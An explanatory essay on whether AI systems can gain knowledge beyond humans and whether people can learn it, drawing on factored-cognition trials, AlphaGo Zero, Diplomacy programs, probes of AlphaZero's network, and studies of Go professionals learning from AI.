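The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could divide up reasoning, an approach called factored cognition. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review assessed single steps of the argument without seeing the rest. Ought accepted the original claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

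Ought analysed 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence classified 55 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and to 69 per cent when the argument had a further level of smaller claims. In this last version, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. These figures depend on cut-off points that Ought chose after seeing the results, and with other cut-offs accuracy fell as low as 55 per cent. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent is only about two claims.

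The judges' mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were adults was spread across the review, so no short quotation could correct this impression. Yudkowsky had this sort of problem in mind, where the answer depends on seeing the whole. Larger arguments might solve it, as Ought hoped. But the trial could not have shown superhuman performance in any case, because experts who had read the entire review supplied the correct answers.

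### Predicting people and being a person

The routes described so far start from what people know or can judge. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the training task of a base model demands more than human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page gives the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author could have multiplied the two primes to get 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict them. Similarly, researchers writing a scientific paper only have to report their results, while the model has to predict them.

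Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. An actress who can predict and act out someone's exact mistakes need not be as error-prone as that person. Likewise, a model that predicts a weak writer's next word may have abilities that the writer lacks. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this argument to reject the common belief that a model can't be more capable than the smartest people who wrote its training text.

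The argument establishes that better prediction would still be rewarded beyond the human level, but not that training will produce it. Critics who commented on Yudkowsky's essay objected that little can be inferred from the best possible score on a task about the score a particular system will reach. They also noted that people face tasks nobody does perfectly, so it is unclear what it means for prediction to be "harder than being an actual human". Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the task demands more than human-level performance.

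Predicting text can demand abilities that models do not learn. Yudkowsky accepts, for example, that language models will not learn to predict the factors of large numbers. Being slightly better at arithmetic brings a model no closer to factorising a 400-digit number, so training has no small improvements to build on. The model can reduce its penalty for wrong predictions only by spreading its probability across the possible digits. Training is more likely to produce superhuman prediction where partial progress is possible, such as in guessing an author's age or mood from a few sentences.

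Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if such models thought as humans do. The training task is weak evidence for this claim about their internal process. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where a language model is a predictor of text, people are also predictors of what their senses will register next. That description doesn't explain how a person does long division, for example.

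### Copying a skill without copying how to learn it

A system that perfectly copies what an expert can do today may still lack the expert's ability to improve. Participants in an online debate about imitation learning illustrated this with AlphaZero. They imagined stopping its chess training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and training a language model on records of its progress up to that point. They asked whether the language model, with its internal numbers, or weights, fixed, could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human player.

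The sceptic in the debate was confident that the model could not learn from the records to improve as AlphaZero had. It might learn to play as AlphaZero did at 2500, but AlphaZero improved because a training program kept adjusting its weights over millions of games, and the model would not get that program from the records. Others replied that search and learning are procedures, so a model could learn to carry them out in writing. They argued that it could list positions, work through the possible replies and revise its estimates, if it could also play about as many games as AlphaZero needed. Nobody in the debate had tested this.

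The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a broader version of the sceptic's argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines a language model whose training text contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Users then give it several textbooks on the subject without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. It processes each word through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks that is too few steps to understand linear algebra, in which many ideas build on earlier ones. Writing notes wouldn't help, in his view, because the unchanged model could understand its notes no better than the textbooks. A human student succeeds because weeks of study change her brain.

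One reply was that good notes could let the model start each step from a conclusion it had already reached. It could write several explanations of a matrix, keep the one that was easiest for it to use and build on that. Training by reward might teach it to do this well. The reply shows that fixed weights are not an absolute barrier, but its author admitted the process might be extremely inefficient. Byrnes accepts that a system could keep learning if developers kept updating its weights. He argues that the ability to learn would then come from the updating procedure, not from the people whose work the system had imitated.

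## What did game programs find by playing without human examples?

Chess endgame tables are the simplest case of mastery without human examples, because the programs that build them don't learn at all. The program lists every position with a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king. It marks the positions where Black is in checkmate as wins for White, then those where White can move to a marked position. Next it marks the positions where every legal move by Black leads to a marked position. It repeats the last two steps, moving further from checkmate each time, until it finds no more wins for White. It then does the same for Black, and the remaining positions are draws.

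A program can easily build a complete table of positions for king and queen against king. Because the board is symmetrical, it needs only ten squares for Black's king, with at most 60 for White's king and 62 for the queen, which makes 37,200 arrangements. White can force checkmate within ten moves from almost all of them. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty. With a complete table, the winning side can always choose the quickest win and the losing side the longest resistance, so both play perfectly.

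The tables overturned some human conclusions. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, although winning can take up to 78 moves. The longest forced win is 262 moves with six pieces on the board and 549 with seven. Under tournament rules, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the international chess federation raised this limit to 75 moves for several endings because the tables had revealed longer wins, but it restored the old limit in 1992.

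The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the longest wins no better than somebody who learned the game yesterday. People usually plan an endgame as a series of smaller aims, such as winning a pawn or driving the king to the edge of the board. The longest wins may go hundreds of moves without any visible progress of this kind. In one 200-move win, White does not touch the pawn until move 119.

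Deep Blue instead searched forwards from the position on the board. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than sixty years to match one second of this search, which makes it non-imitable. But much of Deep Blue's judgement came from people. Its search seldom reached checkmate, so it scored the positions it reached with a formula. IBM's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them had built human chess knowledge into that formula, including the values of the pieces and the safety of the king.

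### AlphaGo and move 37

Computers took almost twenty years after Deep Blue's victory at chess to beat the best human players at Go. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes the delay to Go's complexity. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with 35 in chess, and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. Programmers had also failed to write a good formula for judging who was ahead. The paper introduced AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned to judge this instead.

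AlphaGo's training began with imitation. One network learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games that people had played online, and it chose the human player's move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. A second network learned from 30 million games of self-play to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, the search used the first network to pick promising moves and judged the resulting positions with the second network and quick simulated games.

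AlphaGo's search played better when its suggestions came from the original network, which had learned to imitate human moves, than when they came from the stronger copy trained by reward. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while training by reward concentrates on a single best move.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Google estimated from its data that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's famous 37th move in the second game against Lee. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that the program was creative, according to Google DeepMind's account of the project, *AlphaGo*.

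Move 37's odds of 1 in 10,000 are less remarkable than they sound. With about 250 legal moves available, people could play a move that unlikely as often as once in 40 turns, or three or four times in a game. Move 37 was unusual because it was good, while nearly all such moves would be mistakes. AlphaGo learned which moves to consider from human games, so it could choose a move that people almost never play only if its search and position-judging network strongly favoured it. But Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win, had the same odds. Since a person can also find a good move that people rarely play, move 37 is weak evidence of a different kind of ability.

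### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network started with random weights. Given the current position and the last few moves, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

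Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, where the network supplies new probabilities and a new estimate. The program then updates the average estimate for every move along that line. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of Q, its average estimate so far, and a bonus U:

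U = c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and its average estimate after 79 visits is 0.10. Its bonus is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 80, or 0.075, and its total is 0.175. The network gave move B a probability of 0.05, but its average estimate after four visits is 0.20. Its bonus is 0.05 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.10, and its total is 0.30. The next simulation therefore follows B. If B continues to do well, it will end up with the most visits, although the network initially preferred A.

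The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's first set. The program picks its move from these and plays the game to the end. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the ones that the search produced, and its estimate of the result closer to the actual one. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent of them.

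AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A hundred thousand people playing one game a week each could play that many in about two years, but they could not do the computation behind the games by hand. The network needs about eight billion multiplications to evaluate one position, which would take a person roughly 250 years at one a second, and training required about a trillion evaluations. Human players do use a broadly similar method, though. They look ahead, notice when a move turns out better than they expected, and consider it sooner the next time.

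### How much did giving up human games help?

After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new technique was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. However, the score can't establish that explanation, because DeepMind had also changed the design of the network and the search.

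A third program, AlphaGo Master, allows a fairer comparison. It used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and kept some features that engineers had written by hand. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The version that beat Lee had 3,739 points, AlphaGo Master had 4,858, and an AlphaGo Zero with a larger network and 40 days of training had 5,185. AlphaGo Master was therefore 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee, though both had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero was another 327 points higher and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11, but starting without human games explains at most part of that lead.

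Much of the final program's strength also came from searching during play. When its network chose moves without looking ahead, its rating was only 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. The search could be much slower than Deep Blue's because the network directed it to the most promising moves. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. That is roughly 4,000 positions a second, about one for every 50,000 that Deep Blue could examine.

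### Differences from human play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. In tests on professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network. But with search, the self-taught network beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. They inferred that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

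The figures support a more modest conclusion, because a stronger player will disagree with weaker players' mistakes even if they all play in the same style. The self-taught network had never seen a human game, yet in about half of all positions it chose the professional's move from some 250 possibilities. The larger network that trained for 40 days was stronger but matched the professionals slightly more often, at 51.3 per cent. If self-play led steadily away from human Go, the match rate should have fallen. It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The paper's text says the human-trained network did, but its table gives that network the larger error, 0.207 compared with 0.177.

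AlphaGo Zero's games show the same mixture. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the basic ideas of influence, territory and keeping groups of stones alive. During training it discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and after 47 hours the one it played most often was also common in professional games. It later came to prefer a variation that human players had not known. It was also much slower to master ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, although these are among the first tactics that people learn.

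Chess gave a similar result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by almost the same method. While playing itself, AlphaZero independently found each of the openings that people play most often. Researchers have since looked for human chess concepts inside its network.

This agreement is good evidence that many human ideas about Go and chess describe the games themselves and are not just habits that players pass on. A group of stones with two separate spaces inside it is safe from capture whoever is playing, so any process that rewards winning will favour such groups. Silver and colleagues did give AlphaGo Zero the rules, use the symmetry of the board, and choose a type of network that had worked well for images. But none of these contains a human opening, so shared teaching can't explain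 why much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already familiar to human players.

### Games that need cooperation

Self-play has a theoretical advantage in games such as Go and chess, where two players have exactly opposed interests. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game of this kind, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A self-taught program that found such a strategy would not need information about how people play. In practice, programs only approximate equilibrium strategies, and even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

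The guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Suppose two allies can attack a third player in the north or in the south, and succeed only if they choose the same place. Attacking together in either place is an equilibrium, since neither ally gains by switching alone. A program that has always gone north with copies of itself will fail with people who expect to go south.

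*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA can't consider them all. One network proposes a small number of candidates for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, and both networks learn from the result. To find sets of orders that the first network would miss, DORA also tries changing the orders of neighbouring units in promising candidates.

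DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It scored 87 per cent in 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. But a program the researchers trained to exploit DORA beat it in 90.5 per cent of games.

The seven-player results were very different. In a drawn game, each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all the players' squares, so seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent. The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. One opponent was DipNet, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games and is described in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019). Another was SearchBot, which adds a one-turn lookahead search to networks trained on human games. The researchers also made a variant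 of DORA that started with networks trained on human games and took its candidate moves from the human-trained network throughout self-play.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-based variant | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based variant | DORA | 3.2% |
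| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was slightly below average among copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had probably settled on an equilibrium very different from the one people use, and played well within it. The last two rows support this explanation. The second DORA was trained the same way from different random starting numbers, yet each version did badly among copies of the other. So DORA had learned one of many possible sets of conventions, and would do badly in any group, human or not, that had learned another.

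A Go program can learn good moves from human games or find them itself, but a Diplomacy program needs human games to predict what the other players will do, because self-play can't teach it that. Starting from human games isn't enough either, because the program's play drifts away from human conventions during training.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this drift with a penalty. Their program, Diplodocus, chooses its moves to make this quantity as large as possible:

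expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance measures how far the program's move probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B has an expected score five percentage points higher. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is to play B about 15 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.01, the best compromise is to play B about 94 per cent of the time.

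During self-play, Diplodocus treats every player as having an unknown λ. Some players stay close to human habits, and others mostly pursue a higher score. In matches, it uses a very low λ for itself, so it plays for the best result, but it models the other players as more human-like. In games among a mixed group of programs, its two versions scored 29 and 28 per cent, DORA scored 13 per cent, and a variant that started from human games but was then free to move away from human play scored 15 per cent.

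The researchers next held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each. DORA averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. An average player would be expected to score 14.3 per cent, so DORA was mediocre among people, although it was superhuman in the two-player game.

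The best-rated human averaged 25 per cent over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but the results place it at expert level in that group. Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

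## Can people understand and learn what a superhuman system knows?

AlphaZero found many familiar chess openings by itself, but it may not have chosen them for the same reasons people do. Researchers have therefore looked inside its neural network, first for ideas that human players already use and then for useful ideas that they lack.

The network turns a chess position into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to predict something about the position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. If the probe also works on positions not used to fit it, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

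### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) probed AlphaZero for a wide range of human chess concepts. Some came from the formula that Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, used to score positions. Its programmers had written rules for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

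AlphaZero's network had 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. For each concept and layer, the researchers fitted a formula of this type:

predicted value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂, … are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b. With so many activations, a formula could match the examples by chance, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

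For numerical concepts, they measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For example, if a concept's values have a variance of 4 and the probe's average squared error is 1, r² is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. They also fitted probes directly to the network's input. The input already contains all the information about the position, so the layers can't add any, but they can make it easier to read. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the input, that shows the network has done part of the computation needed to work out the concept.

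Many concepts passed this test. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later layers. The network must therefore look at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's search begins.

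Many of the concepts started to appear around 32,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the way through training, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. Early on, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material (the number and value of each side's pieces). King safety and mobility became important later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces first, but McGrath and colleagues found notable differences between AlphaZero's development and the history of human play.

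Some concepts were hard to predict at every layer, and a disproportionate number of these were about pawns. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, or the penalty on weights may have kept the probes from detecting them. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need many activations to track them.

The errors in predicting Stockfish's score were easier to explain. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network has to take it into account. So the disagreement came from a difference in design rather than a chess idea that people can't understand.

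A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it, or the probe may have detected something that usually accompanies the concept. A more important weakness here is that people chose all the concepts in advance, so the probes could not find any that people lack. A network with every human chess concept and a thousand alien ones would give the same results as a network with only the human ones. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside that overlap.

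### Do concepts become clearer or stranger as systems improve?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that different AI systems will represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. The team found, for instance, that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities among its representations matched those in a vision model. If human concepts also reflect the structure of the world, more capable systems might become easier for people to understand.

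Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inside of neural networks, expected the trend to reverse beyond human ability. He thought that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat better ones have confused concepts, and models approaching human ability have clear concepts again. As models surpass human ability, he expected their concepts to become more and more alien. Both views predict clearer concepts as models approach the human level, so only evidence from models beyond that level can decide between them.

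Language models already predict the next word better than people do. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so reading times show roughly what they expected. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the predictions of larger language models matched reading times less well than those of smaller ones, because the larger models were too good at predicting rare words such as names. This fits Olah's expectation, but a person who had memorised an encyclopedia would also be less surprised by names than other readers, without having any alien concepts. Manoj Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that as image-recognition networks became more accurate, their measures of how alike pictures look first came closer to people's judgements and then moved away. The reversal came at only moderate accuracy, which neither view predicts.

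Chess provides a more direct test. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network similar to a language model. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time for a concept present in half of the positions, so the deeper layers may have held almost no detectable information about some concepts.

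That doesn't mean the deeper layers are unlike human thinking, though. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall for some concepts in AlphaZero, including threats, and suggested that the network had used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A person who has decided on a move also no longer needs to think about every threat that led to the decision. The fall shows that the last layers mainly encode something other than human concepts, but it doesn't show what they encode instead.

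Work on language models in late 2026 suggests that some apparent strangeness came from the methods researchers used to look for meaning. A neuron in a vision model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued in October that the neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

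In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his estimate that nearly 90 per cent of these had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

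*I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent do not measure progress, because the models and standards differed. Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting models at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also warns that neurons with clear meanings could do something unexpected in combination, much as a reader can know every word in a sentence and miss the point.

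Even if Cammarata is right, the result applies mostly to the rising part of Olah's curve. Language models learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if they had few human concepts. Neurons that people can label are weaker evidence about abilities that go beyond the training text. A better test would be whether people can learn the ideas behind something a system does better than any person.

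### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and then teach them to grandmasters. The researchers could not use ordinary probes because nobody could name these concepts in advance. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the task to looking for a needle in a haystack.

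They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Like a probe, a direction is a list of weights that gives each position a score. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that scored the preferred line higher while using as few activations as possible. For example, suppose three activations are 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 3 in a rejected one. A direction that uses only the first activation can score the preferred line higher. The positions that score highest on a direction then serve as examples of the concept.

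Most directions found this way are useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. They kept a concept only if the weaker version chose the final version's moves more often after this training than after training on unrelated positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

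The second filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main activation patterns for positions from AlphaZero's own games and, separately, for positions from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

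In the study, four grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated several concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The result is encouraging but weak. If each player were equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would improve in about one in sixteen such studies. The second set of positions may also have been slightly easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so it is hard to know whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got a better sense of the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. For example, a player who noticed that the answers were often quiet moves could score higher by looking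 for quiet moves in every position.

The first filter selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, and these are probably among the easiest for people too. The study's results therefore can't be used to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The other 97.6 per cent of candidates were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Many may have been accidental differences between two lines of play rather than concepts, and a grandmaster might still understand a concept that a weaker network can't learn.

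Searching only for directions can miss other kinds of concepts. Suppose an attack works if a player has an open file or a strong knight, but not both, because the knight would then block the file. The score on a direction is a weighted sum, so no direction that uses only those two features can be high when exactly one is present and low otherwise. The network could create a separate activation for the combination, which a direction would find. But if it handles the combination in a more complicated way, this method would miss it, even if a person could easily understand it.

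Despite these limits, the study is relevant to the argument about cognitive closure. It provides at least tentative evidence that a system trained without human games had learned concepts that experts didn't know but could begin to use after seeing a few examples. It found no sign of a concept that people could never grasp, though the filters would probably have removed any such concept.

### What professional Go players learned

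Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale since 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

To judge each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it ranked best. The quality of the player's move was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97.

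The quality of human Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. This move should come later as the records grow, because more sequences have already appeared, but after 2016 it came sooner.

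The new moves also got better. Before superhuman AI, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 points per move would add roughly 18 percentage points to a player's chance of beating an opponent who had not improved.

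Shin and colleagues found several signs that players did not achieve this simply by memorising the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had already left all known sequences by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from AI games to the records, as if they had been played just before 2016. The rise in new sequences hardly changed, so the players were not simply copying those games.

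These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they do not rule out memory of smaller patterns. A player can use a memorised sequence in one corner of the board even when the full position is new. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be its second, which the player could also have learned from a program. Professionals probably learned both patterns and some of the reasons for them, but the data can't separate the two.

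The timing is strong evidence that AI caused the improvement, since nothing comparable had happened in the previous 66 years. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies AI suggested.

Evidence about playing style is less clear. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate the strength of the links between them. Their measure, strategic tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. When tension is higher, a move in one place is more likely to affect several others. Two groups joined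 by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1. Three groups have a tension of 2 if every pair has such a link, and about 1.4 if one of those links is missing.

Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026 and came closer to the level in games between strong programs. General improvement does not easily explain this rise, because stronger players' games usually have less tension. Beginners create a lot by starting fights everywhere. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled.

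But the rise began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory over Lee. The researchers point out that Go programs such as Crazy Stone were becoming stronger at that time. That explanation is doubtful, because no program beat a professional without a handicap until 2015, and it is unclear why professionals would have copied much weaker programs. Human fashions may have started the trend. AI more plausibly explains the peak from 2016 to 2019, which coincides with the rise in quality that Shin and colleagues found.

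Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals' error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the rates for a mixed group of programs seem to stay low. So players may have adopted a more complex style without gaining the programs' ability to handle it. An idea such as "leave this corner for later" is easy to learn, but a person still has to calculate what happens when four unsettled fights affect one another. AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without search, but people can learn the network's judgement more easily than they can copy the search.

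### When machine discoveries spread

We can't tell from Go what players would have found without AI, because the game has only one history. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) compared what people find with and without AI in an experiment with 1,155 participants. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. The researchers expected few people to find this strategy, because people tend to avoid immediate losses.

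The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs trained by reward. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. Each network was new, so players had to learn a general strategy rather than a particular route.

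Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups that started with programs. Nine of these groups kept it through all four later generations, and the other six lost it. In the first generation after the programs, people in the 15 groups scored about 405 points more than those in the all-human groups, and in the last generation they scored about 229 more. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them understood the strategy well enough to describe accepting losses when asked to write down how they had played.

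The strategy fits in one sentence, so it is much simpler than anything in Go. The programs also had more practice, completing 1,000 networks in five minutes of training while people completed six. One person found the strategy in minutes, and someone with a few days to practise might well have found it too. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep a discovery they would rarely have made themselves, but it doesn't show that they can learn something they could never have discovered.

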